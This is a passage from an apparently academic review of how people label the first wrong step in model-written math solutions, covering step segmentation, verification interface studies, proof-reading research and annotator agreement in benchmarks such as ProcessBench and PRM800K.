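As the previous section explained, the label for a missing case depends on the project's convention. For example, a ten-step proof about all real numbers might propose in s₀ to treat positive numbers and then negative ones. Steps s₁ to s₄ cover the positive numbers, s₅ to s₈ cover the negative numbers, and s₉ concludes that the result holds for every real number. The proof never mentions zero. If the convention is to mark the last step, the label is s₉. If it is to mark the text just before the gap, the label is s₈. An annotator might also blame the plan in s₀, nine steps before the conclusion.

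All three annotators could have noticed the same omission. Counting adjacent steps as agreement would reconcile s₈ with s₉ but not with s₀, and cutting the two cases into finer steps would put s₀ even further from the other two. The ambiguity would mostly disappear if s₀ instead stated that every real number is either positive or negative, because annotators can mark that false statement under any of the five rules. However carefully a labelling project chooses its step boundaries, it therefore also needs to tell annotators which step to mark when something is missing.

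A boundary can even create an error. Suppose a solution to x² + x = 0, the equation from the previous section, contains the sentence "Dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0, provided that x is not 0." This is sound as one step. If a line break separates off the condition, the first part divides by x with no restriction, and an annotator who judges it alone should reject it. An annotator who reads ahead might accept it. The calculation above assumed that the cut would not change the judgement in this way.

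Long steps cause a different problem, because marking a step as wrong doesn't identify which of its claims is wrong. In the ProcessBench problem about cos 568°, step s₂ recalls the permitted range for n, remarks that cosine is symmetric about 180°, states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), applies this to 208° and simplifies the result to cos(−28°). The remark about symmetry is true, but the formula is wrong and should be cos θ = cos(360° − θ). An annotator who objected to the remark rather than the formula would still give the label "2", and the project would count this as agreement. Asking annotators to highlight the false words, or to write a short note, would show which claim they objected to.

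Very short steps let annotators locate an error more precisely but give them more to look at. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) took 13 long model-written solutions from DeltaBench, a benchmark that labels errors only by section, and cut them into sentences. This produced 2,030 sentences, an average of 156 per solution, but only 1,171 made a checkable claim. The rest were remarks such as "This seems reasonable". Filtering these out before labelling, as the researchers did, keeps the marks precise to the sentence and gives annotators less to judge.

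A reasonable compromise is to make each step one claim, together with its conditions and the calculation that supports it. Yeadon and colleagues' prompt comes closest to this, but a model may not follow such a prompt consistently, so someone should check the step boundaries before annotation starts.

### Experiments on layout

The calculation covers only how step boundaries affect scoring, but they might also affect how people read the solution. Short steps might help people focus on one claim at a time, but they might also produce more false alarms. If an annotator wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, a sound five-step solution has a 9.6% chance of receiving a false mark. Cutting the same solution into twelve steps raises that chance to 21.5%, unless the annotator makes fewer mistakes on shorter steps.

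Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, measured how a solution's layout affects people's ability to check it. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and analysed the results of 125, excluding four whose average time per question was implausibly short or long. Each student saw ten solutions to grade-school problems in one randomly assigned layout. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of planted error. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, typed in the step with the error. The solutions had four to seven steps, so random guessing would find the wrong step between 14% and 25% of the time.

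The plain layout presented the solution as ordinary text. The other three layouts put the problem and a summary in a side panel and gave each variable its own colour. One of these showed the text one step at a time, another turned the solution into lines of simplified computer code, and the third drew it as a diagram of connected values.

| Layout | Correct verdict on the solution | Correct step named | Mean time per solution |
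|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive layouts beat plain text by a statistically significant margin on both accuracy measures. The verdict scores are hard to interpret, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong and a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The step scores are better evidence. They were 19 percentage points higher with the diagram than with plain text, a large improvement for problems that undergraduates should find easy.

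The evidence that layout affects speed is less convincing, since no pair of layouts differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference, but they give the same test statistic (13.12) and p-value (0.004) for verdicts, step naming and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least some of these figures are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of layouts have their own statistics and don't depend on these figures.

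The study can't show whether segmentation caused the improvement. The layout that displayed one step at a time also added the side panel, the summary and the colours, and any of these could have helped. The diagram may also have changed what counts as a step, since each node holds a value rather than a sentence or a line of working. Students rated the individual features afterwards, but a favourable rating doesn't show that a feature improved accuracy.

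Showing steps one at a time may not be what helped. In a similar test by Yeadon and colleagues, eight language models judged each step without seeing any later ones. On average, they found the first wrong step in 19.6% of flawed solutions, down from 26.1% when they saw the whole solution. People may differ from models, and the students in Zhou and colleagues' study could move back and forth between steps before answering. The models also had to make a separate decision at every step, so hiding the later steps may not have caused the drop.

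Chen and colleagues built an interface for much longer solutions, including one with 97 steps. It marks suspected errors, draws links between steps that depend on each other, and lets the reader switch between a list of sentences and a list of larger sections. Sixteen people used it on two solutions and rated its help in locating wrong steps at 6.25 out of 7. The researchers didn't measure how often these people were right or how long they took, and they didn't compare the interface with plain text or the sentence view with the section view.

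Neither study isolates the effect of segmentation on human annotators. To isolate it, an experiment would give annotators identical text and change only the step boundaries. Each solution would have several versions: one sentence per step, one claim per step, larger steps made by merging those, and steps of the same size with shifted boundaries. Each annotator would see one randomly chosen version of a solution, with the same fonts, colours and controls throughout. About half the solutions should be sound, to measure false alarms, and the flawed ones should include missing cases as well as false statements.

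Annotators would mark a step as usual, then highlight the sentence they object to or the place where something is missing. The highlights could be compared across versions, however the solution is cut. If segmentation affects only the scoring, people should highlight the same places equally often in all versions, and agreement between step marks should differ only as the arithmetic predicts. If short steps help people read, highlights should be more accurate in the versions with shorter steps.

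Such an experiment need not be large. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct localisation from 66% to 76%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 320 judgements of flawed solutions per version. If each person judged ten flawed solutions, that would be 32 people per version, about the size of Zhou and colleagues' groups. The number needed would be somewhat higher, because judgements by the same person, or of the same solution, are not independent.

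## How people read a solution to check it

Most research on how people check solutions comes from mathematics education, where researchers have observed students and mathematicians deciding whether a written argument proves a theorem. Selden and Selden (2003) call this validation in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*. It can involve recalling theorems, filling in calculations and proving small results, so it often takes much more work than you would expect from the proof's length. Part of it happens outside the reader's awareness, which makes it hard to observe.

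### The work at each step

To judge a step, a reader has to work out what it claims, identify what the claim depends on, check whether the claim follows, and decide whether any missing reasoning is acceptable. Readers can make mistakes in any of these tasks.

Readers who check only the calculation in a step can miss a false claim about what its numbers stand for. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem that asks how many watermelons Carl started with if he sells them for $3 each and goes home with $105 and 18 watermelons. A model-written solution says that Carl made 18 × $3 = $54 from selling 18 watermelons, subtracts this from $105, divides the remaining $51 by $3 and answers 17. The arithmetic is all correct, but the first step is wrong because the 18 watermelons are the ones Carl didn't sell. He sold 105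 ÷ 3 = 35, so he started with 35 + 18 = 53.

A reader can also lose track of what a claim rests on. Selden and Selden used the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. One student's attempt starts by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3 and continues "Then n = 3m", which is what the student has to prove. The student then correctly calculates n² from it, so a reader who only compares neighbouring formulas may see nothing wrong. In an earlier paper, *Unpacking the Logic of Statements* (1995), Selden and Selden argue that students who struggle to work out a statement's logical structure often can't ask the questions that a check requires.

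The inference itself may be false yet pass a quick test. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, used a flawed argument that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, such as 5, 13 and 17. Its fifth line states that any number of this form has a prime factor of the same form. A reader who tries 5, 13, 17 and 25 will find no exception, but 9 is one, because its only prime factor is 3. The same statement about numbers of the form 4k + 3 is true, which makes the false one easier to believe. The theorem is also true, so readers can't detect the mistake from the conclusion.

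Finally, the reader may have to judge whether a gap in the reasoning counts as an error. Another student's attempt at the multiple-of-3 theorem goes straight from n·n = 3x to "Thus 3 | n", meaning that 3 divides n. The conclusion follows because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but the student doesn't mention that fact. Selden and Selden reject the argument because filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem. Whether an annotator should do the same depends on the labelling rule.

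Inglis and Alcock use the word "warrant" for the justification that connects a claim to what came before. Writers often leave it out, so readers have to notice that a step needs one, infer what it is and decide whether it is valid. A reader can also go through a line without agreeing to it or rejecting it, which Selden and Selden count as an error even if the line is correct. Step labels don't show this error, because an annotator who checked a valid step and one who only read it will both mark it correct.

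### Verdicts on whole proofs

Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates individually for about an hour each, early in their first course on writing proofs. The students read four short arguments for the multiple-of-3 theorem, all written by earlier students on the course. Argument A contains many errors, B is a valid but clumsy proof, C has the gap described above, and D starts from n = 3m and so proves only the converse. The students thought aloud as they decided whether each argument was a proof, and then went through all four again.

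At the start of the first reading, 15 of the 32 verdicts (46%) were correct. By the end of the second, 26 (81%) were correct. Selden and Selden describe the initial result as about what students would have achieved by chance, but that comparison counts nine "unsure" answers as failures. Of the 23 definite verdicts, 15 (65%) were right. This is still weak evidence of skill, since coin tosses would get at least 15 right about one time in ten.

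Two later experiments reused the four arguments. For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) recruited eight research-active mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States, none of them specialists in number theory. They thought aloud while judging the four student arguments and up to four harder ones, which he presented as submissions to an expository journal. Inglis and Alcock tested 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. They read the four arguments, plus the one about primes and one from calculus, on a screen that recorded their eye movements, and gave a verdict on each.

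The table shows how many people in each group accepted the four shared arguments as valid. The figures for Selden and Selden count the students' final verdicts.

| Argument | Undergraduates, Selden and Selden (of 8) | Undergraduates, Inglis and Alcock (of 18) | Mathematicians, Weber (of 8) | Mathematicians, Inglis and Alcock (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: many errors | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B: valid but clumsy | 8 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
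| C: gap | 2 | 4 | 2, with 1 undecided | 5 |
| D: proves the converse | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

No mathematician in either experiment accepted A or D, and all 12 mathematicians at Loughborough also rejected the flawed argument about primes. The Loughborough mathematicians therefore rejected these three arguments in all 36 cases, while the undergraduates there rejected them in 26 of 54 (48%).

The mathematicians agreed much less about B and C. Five of those at Loughborough rejected B, which Selden and Selden consider a proof. One complained that it had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order, and one of Weber's participants rejected it for its awkward opening. Neither experiment gave the mathematicians a detailed rule for what counts as valid, so these verdicts reflect their personal standards as well as their ability to find mistakes.

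### Reading line by line

Weber also analysed how his participants judged individual lines. He counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a claim that could be right or wrong:

| Response | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted at once, without comment | 122 |
| Rejected | 20 |
| Left undecided | 6 |
| Accepted after working out a reason | 77 |

Of the 77 claims that needed some work, 71 were in the harder arguments. The mathematicians wrote or spoke something close to a proper proof for only 15 of the 77. For another 33 they gave an informal reason, such as asking how else two numbers could multiply to leave remainder 3. They accepted 19 after looking only at examples, and the remaining ten explanations did not fit any category.

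The examples were usually well chosen. In seven of the 19 cases, the mathematician saw from one example why the claim had to hold in general. But six times they accepted a claim because they had looked for a counterexample and found none, and twice because it held in a single case. One of these two claims was that adding 1 to an even power of 3 gives a number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8. The mathematician accepted it after calculating 3² + 1 = 10. The claim is true, since every even power of 3 is a power of 9 and so leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. But anyone who used the same method on the false line about primes, and tried 13 before 9, would accept that line too.

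Eye movements provide evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. Inglis and Alcock found that mathematicians moved their gaze between lines 78.8 times per argument, compared with 53.3 for undergraduates. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. The undergraduates spent 55% of their looking time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on formulas, so the percentages differed because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic.

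The researchers think that the mathematicians were looking for missing warrants. To test this, they counted how often readers of the argument about primes looked from a line to the one before and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for lines that needed a warrant than for lines that didn't, and undergraduates 5.0 more times. But six pairs of neighbouring lines needed a warrant and two did not. If the counts are totals, as they appear to be, mathematicians would show a larger difference even if they looked back more often for all lines, whether or not a warrant was needed. The gaze data show that experts compare neighbouring lines more, but are weaker evidence that experts know which lines to compare.

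Researchers disagree about whether experts get an overview of a proof before checking its details. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, distinguish line-by-line reading from modular reading, in which the reader checks how larger parts of the argument fit together. Seven of the eight mathematicians in the 2008 study identified the overall method, such as proof by contradiction, before checking the details, and several said they first read through the whole proof. At Loughborough, however, mathematicians had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line, which doesn't fit a quick initial skim. Weber and Mejia-Ramos replied that a finer analysis of the same data revealed skimming. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, rejected that analysis, arguing that it rested on an invalid assumption.

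This matters for first-error labelling because annotators may stop at the first bad step. Stopping there is safe if every error can be detected from the lines above it. A missing case can't be detected that way, and an annotator without an overview of the whole argument may not notice that a case is needed.

### Naming the faulty line

Readers can detect an error in a proof without finding where it is. Weber describes an earlier study he did with Lara Alcock, in which 13 undergraduates judged a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of the six had a legitimate mathematical reason.

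None of the three experiments in the table above scored how well participants located errors. Selden and Selden asked students to point out the problematic parts of an argument but calculated accuracy only for the verdicts. Weber recorded reactions to individual lines but did not score them against a list of the faulty lines. Inglis and Alcock collected a verdict and a confidence rating, and only some participants volunteered their reasons.

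The two tasks can have different answers, as they do for Argument A. Its first error is the second sentence, which contains the equation n² = (3n + 1)² and then an algebra mistake. But Selden and Selden point out that these errors don't affect whether the argument is a proof, because the next sentence only repeats something already assumed. The argument fails because one of its two cases never reaches the required conclusion and the other reaches it without justification. An annotator should therefore mark the second sentence, though a mathematician explaining the verdict might reasonably discuss the ending. Most of the students spent considerable time puzzling over the second sentence, apparently without noticing that it was irrelevant to the verdict.

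Daheim and colleagues recruited teachers through the online platform Prolific to find the first error in solutions to grade-school math problems. The teachers were from the US, Canada and the UK and had an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice problem, each teacher checked five solutions per session. They marked the exact step of the first error, put the error into one of eight categories, such as misunderstanding the question or a numerical mistake, and described it. The researchers discarded work whose descriptions didn't follow the required format. The resulting dataset has 1,002 solutions to 612 problems.

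A second teacher marked 10% of the solutions, and Cohen's kappa was 0.75. Assuming chance agreement was about 25%, the two teachers named the same step about 81% of the time. This suggests that experienced teachers can locate errors fairly consistently in short solutions to easy problems when they have a reference solution, though it doesn't show how often they were right.

For *MathEDU*, Hsu, Tang and Yen (2025) collected solutions to word problems from six university students, and three experts in mathematics education marked the wrong steps in each. Of the 4,048 solutions, 998 were incorrect. The experts' agreement on the category of error was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Hsu and colleagues give no figure for agreement on which steps were wrong.

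In one example from the dataset, two trains of equal length travel in the same direction at 46 and 36 km/h, and the faster one takes 144 seconds to pass the other. The student converts the difference in speed to 100/36 metres per second, multiplies by 144 and gives 400 metres as the length of each train. The dataset marks the last equation as wrong. Its arithmetic is correct, but 400 metres is the combined length of both trains, so the student should have halved it. Two experts could easily agree that the student had misunderstood overtaking but disagree about where the error is, with one marking the equation and the other marking the missing division after it.

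Other research gives less reason for confidence in teachers. Weber cites Eric Knuth's interviews with 16 well-qualified high school teachers, many of whom accepted flawed arguments as proofs. He also cites a study of trainee elementary teachers, who often judged arguments by their form, accepting flawed ones in a traditional two-column layout and rejecting valid ones written in paragraphs. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Daheim and colleagues, because proofs are harder to check than grade-school calculations and neither group had the kind of practice and reference solutions that Daheim and colleagues provided.

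### What expertise changes

Expertise clearly helps people detect false claims, at least in short proofs. Different standards can't explain a gap as large as the one between 36 out of 36 and 26 out of 54, because the three arguments contain definite mistakes. Expertise probably also helps people locate the mistake. Weber's participants who rejected argument D did so as soon as they reached the unjustified assumption. But nobody has measured how much expertise helps with this by giving experts and novices the same flawed solutions and scoring which line they name as wrong.

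Experts agree no more than undergraduates about whether a proof with a gap is valid. On arguments B and C and the calculus argument, the Loughborough mathematicians gave 18 verdicts of "valid" and 18 of "invalid". The undergraduates split almost as evenly, 26 to 28. More undergraduates than mathematicians rejected argument C (78% compared with 58%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A possible explanation is that mathematicians can fill the gap themselves. All eight of Weber's participants saw which theorem would justify the missing inference, but had difficulty deciding whether a student on that course could assume it.

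The calculus argument caused a similar problem. It derives the integral of 1/x as a limit of the usual formula for powers of x. One mathematician objected that whether this works depends on how the writer defines the exponential and the logarithm. Another thought it was probably valid but said there were "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians about one argument from undergraduate calculus (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). They disagreed substantially over its validity, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident, understandably, since they could point to a specific fault while the others could only say they had found none. So when two annotators disagree, one may be more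 confident only because they are the one who thinks they found an error.

Mathematicians don't disagree this much about all proofs. In Weber and Czocher's *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (2019), 94 mathematicians evaluated five arguments. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but strongly agreed that the proofs using standard methods were valid. A written rule about gaps should therefore matter most for solutions that leave important assumptions unstated, and less for routine derivations.

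Experts also judge the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. Six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they would be quicker to assume a doubtful statement was wrong if a student had written it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated arguments that the researchers attributed either to undergraduates or to fellow mathematicians, and their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the attribution.

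Familiarity with the subject can make a reader more or less careful. One of Weber's mathematicians relied on intuition in his own field and checked every step elsewhere. Another said he would work more carefully in his own field and would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar one. If a project recruits specialists, some may therefore read more closely while others take more shortcuts.

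### Time, fatigue, position and type of error

More time doesn't guarantee a better check. One of Selden and Selden's students spent 15 minutes on argument A and still accepted it, objecting only to what he took to be a minor notation problem. Most of Weber's participants judged all four student arguments in under ten minutes. At Loughborough, total reading time didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although a sample of 30 people could easily miss a moderate difference in speed. The figures for time on formulas imply that both groups spent about two minutes per argument, and the mathematicians seem to have used that time better.

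Rereading may help. In Selden and Selden's study, 56% of the students' verdicts were correct at the end of the first reading and 72% at the start of the second. But the interviewer was also the students' course instructor, and her questions encouraged them to look again. One student initially called argument D a proof and changed her mind only after several questions and 30 seconds of silence. The final round also ruled out "unsure" as an answer. Among definite verdicts, accuracy rose from 65% to 81%. The study can't separate the effect of a second reading from that of a teacher's prompts.

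None of these studies measured fatigue. Inglis and Alcock inserted two newspaper passages as a break before the last two arguments, and Daheim and colleagues kept sessions to five solutions, but neither study compared performance with and without these measures. Their results come from people who were rested or nearly so, whereas a paid annotator may read solutions for hours.

The evidence on how a step's position affects checking is hard to interpret. In Daheim and colleagues' data, solutions average about six steps, and annotators marked most first errors in the first three. The model may have made most of its first mistakes there, but the same pattern would appear if annotators read early steps more suspiciously or lost concentration later on. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to plant errors at known positions.

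There is better evidence that the type of error matters. Selden and Selden's students mostly noticed local faults. Five of the eight commented on notation in argument A, such as the equation n² = 9n², but only two recognised that argument D proved the converse of the theorem. The Loughborough undergraduates accepted D more often than any other flawed argument. The two students who recognised the converse were the only ones of the eight who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. Solving a problem first may therefore help people check someone else's solution, though it can also mislead them. One of the two had made a false start on her own proof and wrongly thought argument A contained the same mistake.

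### From human-written proofs to model-written solutions

The percentages in these experiments probably don't apply to model-written solutions, because the proofs had at most nine lines and the readers judged whole arguments without a detailed labelling rule. The broader patterns are more likely to apply, because they concern what a reader must do to check any argument. People will probably still find a wrong assumption harder to spot than a wrong sum, and still disagree about gaps in the reasoning.

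Fluent writing may make it easier to work out what a solution claims. Human solutions can be very terse. One student in Hsu and colleagues' dataset averaged 0.3 words per problem apart from the mathematics, and the wordiest averaged 6.8, so a teacher has to guess what the equations mean. A model usually explains what each quantity stands for, and in the watermelon solution the misreading of the problem is written out in plain words.

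But a polished solution also gives readers less reason to slow down. Clumsy wording made mathematicians suspicious of student arguments, sometimes unfairly, as with B. Selden and Selden's students tended to treat a feeling of understanding as evidence of correctness. One wrote that D was the easiest for her to understand and judged it a proof. If easy reading has the same effect on annotators, they will miss more errors in well-written solutions, but they should also reject fewer sound ones for their style.

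Daheim and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how fluent prose affects finding errors, because the language model GPT-3.5 wrote their "student" solutions. The teachers in the study located errors fairly consistently, but the problems were easy and the teachers had a reference solution. A direct test would be to rewrite students' flawed solutions in fluent prose, keeping the same mistakes, and compare how often annotators find the first error in each version.

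The habit of helping an author may be the hardest to transfer safely to checking a model's solutions. Weber's participants said that when a colleague's proof contains something strange, they look for a reading that makes sense of it. This is sensible when the author probably had a reason. But a model can write an equally confident sentence without a valid reason, and an annotator who supplies one will pass a step that the solution doesn't justify.

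## How often annotators agree

Two annotators named the same first wrong step 92% of the time in one project and 43% of the time in another. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the material, since the first project used grade-school word problems and the second used physics questions that leading language models often get wrong. But the projects also selected their annotators differently and asked them different questions. Some projects dropped the people or solutions that caused the most disagreement before calculating agreement.

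### Grade-school word problems

Uesato and colleagues tested candidates on model-written solutions for which three of the researchers had all named the same first mistake. To pass, a candidate had to get at least three of four solutions right, and 21 of 91 did. Someone who finds the right step half the time would pass 31% of the time, so about 28 of 91 such people would pass. If all the candidates had been equally able, 21 passes would imply an accuracy of about 44%. Their ability surely varied, and some may hardly have tried, but the result suggests that unselected recruits often fail to locate a mistake that three researchers find clear, even in grade-school arithmetic.

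A four-question test also lets some weak annotators through. To find them, the researchers gave 20% of the training problems to two annotators each and removed anyone whose agreement rate was below 75%. Four of the 21 annotators fell below this threshold, and when the researchers read the disputed solutions, they found that these four had usually made the mistake. The four had produced 21% of the training labels, and removing their work cut the number of annotated problems from 675 to 530.

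The 92% figure is the agreement among the annotators who remained, on the same problems the researchers had used to remove the others. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the figure upwards, but they expect the effect to be small because the annotators fell into two fairly distinct groups, one with high agreement and one with low. If the project paired annotators at random, about 38% of pairs would have included at least one of the four who were removed. If those pairs agreed 75% of the time, overall agreement before the removal would have been roughly 86%.

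It also helped that the researchers annotated only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and that the solutions averaged about six steps. Uesato and colleagues note that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains a fairly clear-cut mistake, while a mistake in a solution with a correct answer can be more subtle.

### Error rates with one vote or two

Annotators agreed much less on whether a solution with a correct final answer contained any error (kappa 0.34, as given earlier). They read 200 such solutions from each of ten versions of the model, and two people labelled each solution. Uesato and colleagues published three error rates for each version: the share of solutions in which both annotators saw an error, the share in which at least one did, and the average of the two annotators' rates, which is always halfway between the other two. The table shows these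 rates for four of the ten versions.

| Version of the model | Both annotators see an error | Average | At least one sees an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers, solution chosen by majority vote | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| Trained on final answers, solution chosen by a reward model | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| Trained on human-written solutions, solution chosen by majority vote | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
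| Trained on human-written solutions, then by reinforcement learning, solution chosen by a reward model | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

For the version in the top row, at least one annotator saw an error in 31.7% of the solutions and both did in 7.9%, so they disagreed on 23.8%. Both saw an error in only a quarter of the solutions where at least one did. Across all ten versions, that share was 18%.

Requiring both annotators to mark an error, rather than just one, can reverse a comparison between models. Choosing solutions with a reward model after training on final answers gives a lower error rate than majority voting after training on human-written solutions if both annotators must mark an error (2.1% against 4.8%), but a higher one if one annotator is enough (22.8% against 18.0%). Both rules can miscount errors, because requiring two votes leaves out real errors that one annotator overlooked,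 while accepting a single vote counts every false alarm.

### Labellers checked against the researchers

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues checked each labeller with quality-control questions. On each question, the researchers marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, so more than one answer could pass. Labellers took the screening test mentioned earlier, with its 75% pass mark, before the second phase.

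The 30-question test can only roughly separate good labellers from bad ones. A labeller who would agree with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has a 28% chance of passing, and one who would agree 80% of the time has a 24% chance of failing. The researchers therefore kept checking labellers during the second phase, randomly mixing 10 to 20 more quality-control problems into each of its ten rounds. They removed labellers whose quality slipped too far and used the results to write teaching material about common mistakes.

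These checks don't measure how often two labellers would agree. If each matches the researchers 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 56% of the questions. They would also agree whenever they made the same mistake. The threshold alone doesn't guarantee much agreement, though most of the labellers probably did better than the minimum.

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and used 75,000 of those solutions for training. They left out quality-control labels and labels from tasks that the labeller could not complete, which removed about a quarter of the solutions. If many of these were removed because they were too hard to judge, the remaining labels cover an easier set of solutions than the labellers saw.

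### Expert votes on competition problems

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three experts independently label each solution. The experts first had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. If the three labels were not all the same, the researchers added a fourth annotator and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. They discarded the solution if no three of the five labels matched. They also discarded the solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong final answer but in which the annotators found no error. Most of these were olympiad-level.

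The table shows how many annotators it took to get three matching labels, as a share of the solutions that the researchers kept.

| Subset and final label | Three annotators | Four annotators | Five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, error | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| GSM8K, no error | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH, error | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| MATH, no error | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench, error | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
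| OlympiadBench, no error | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH, error | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Omni-MATH, no error | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

Unanimous agreement falls steadily from grade-school problems to olympiad problems. It is also much lower for solutions with an error, partly because annotators who think a solution is correct all give the same label, while those who reject an Omni-MATH solution can still choose among eight or nine steps. Although the flawed grade-school solutions were short, a third of them needed at least a fourth annotator.

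The last column covers solutions for which two of the five annotators chose a different label from the one ProcessBench uses. These make up more than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. In the answer key, labels backed by only three annotators count as much as unanimous ones.

### What discarding disputed solutions does

In ProcessBench, the first three annotators all agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions. But the researchers had discarded about 30% of the solutions that annotators read, and almost none of those had a unanimous vote. Counting the discarded solutions, the first three annotators all agreed on about 46%. About 24% got three matching labels after one or two more annotators labeled them, and the remaining 30% never did.

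The same figures set an upper limit on how often two annotators agreed. Three annotators form three pairs, and when they are not unanimous, at most one pair agrees. Two annotators therefore gave exactly the same label, counting "none" as a label, at most 64% of the time (46% plus a third of the remaining 54%). For the solutions in the published benchmark, the same calculation gives a limit of 77%.

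Discarding these solutions is sensible for an answer key. If five experts can't produce three matching labels, marking a model wrong for choosing a different step would be arbitrary. But agreement on the remaining solutions doesn't measure how well experts do the task, because someone labelling a new batch will also meet disputed solutions and can't know in advance which they are. Zheng and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that some olympiad-level labels may still be wrong and that discarding disputed solutions may have removed particularly hard problems.

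Removing annotators has a similar effect on the published figure, but the justification is different. Uesato and colleagues removed four people who had usually made identifiable mistakes, so their replacements could be expected to do better. Replacing the ProcessBench experts might not help much if the disagreement comes from the solutions.

### A simple model of the votes

The ProcessBench figures can be used to test a simple model of disagreement, in which each solution has a majority label and every annotator independently gives some other label with the same probability q. The following calculation is only an illustration, since it ignores the chance that three annotators agree on a different label.

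The first three annotators are unanimous with probability (1 − q)³. A solution needs exactly four annotators if one of the first three dissents and the fourth does not, which has probability 3q(1 − q)³. It needs five if two of the first four dissent and the fifth does not. There are six ways to choose the two dissenters, so the probability is 6q²(1 − q)³. Dividing out the common factor gives the ratio of three-, four- and five-annotator cases among the solutions that the researchers keep:

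1 : 3q : 6q²

Each value of q in the next table reproduces the observed rate of unanimous agreement on flawed solutions in one subset. The other columns compare the predictions from that value with the data.

| Subset | q | Four annotators, predicted | Four annotators, observed | Five annotators, predicted | Five annotators, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.13 | 26% | 21.3% | 7% | 12.1% |
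| MATH | 0.17 | 30% | 24.4% | 10% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.21 | 33% | 24.1% | 14% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.24 | 35% | 25.6% | 17% | 26.6% |

The model consistently predicts too many solutions that need only a fourth opinion, too few that need a fifth, and far too few discards. With q at 0.24, at most about 10% of solutions would end without three matching labels, and fewer in the easier subsets, but the actual share was about 30% overall.

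Experts therefore disagree more on some solutions than on others. When one expert dissents from the majority on a solution, another is more likely to do so too. If the project assigned experts to solutions at random, differences in skill between them would not produce this pattern by themselves, because each new label would have the same average chance of differing from the majority and the ratio above would still hold.

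A statistical model with two kinds of solution can match the Omni-MATH figures exactly. It assumes that experts always agree on about 31% of the flawed solutions that the researchers kept, and that on the rest each expert gives the majority label only 48% of the time. The match doesn't prove the model correct, because the model has two adjustable numbers and only two independent figures to reproduce. But the model also implies that about 44% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions failed to get three matching labels, which is at least plausible for the hardest subset of a project that discarded 30% overall.

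Annotators may disagree about a solution because its mistake is hard to find or because the labelling rule allows two answers, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which. More votes can help identify a hard-to-find mistake if experts choose the correct step more often than any particular wrong one, but when the rule allows two answers, more votes only show which reading is more popular.

### Reviewed labels for olympiad proofs

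Labelling one olympiad proof for Hard2Verify could take up to four hours, so five independent votes could take up to 20 hours per proof. Pandit and colleagues used reviewers instead. They began with a pilot in which they labelled three proofs themselves, discussed samples with the annotators and revised the instructions. Each proof then went through one round of annotation and three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. The researchers also spot-checked batches as they arrived.

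The reported times suggest that reviewers probably checked the existing labels instead of working through each proof from the beginning. At 90 minutes to grade a proof and 63 to review it, 200 proofs would take 510 hours, which fits the project's stated total of more than 500. The 63 minutes therefore seem to cover all three rounds of review, or about 21 minutes each, compared with 90 for the first annotator. Checking existing labels can catch slips and misreadings of the instructions. But people may accept a label they have been shown more readily than they would have chosen it, so approval from three reviewers is weaker evidence than matching labels from three people who worked separately.

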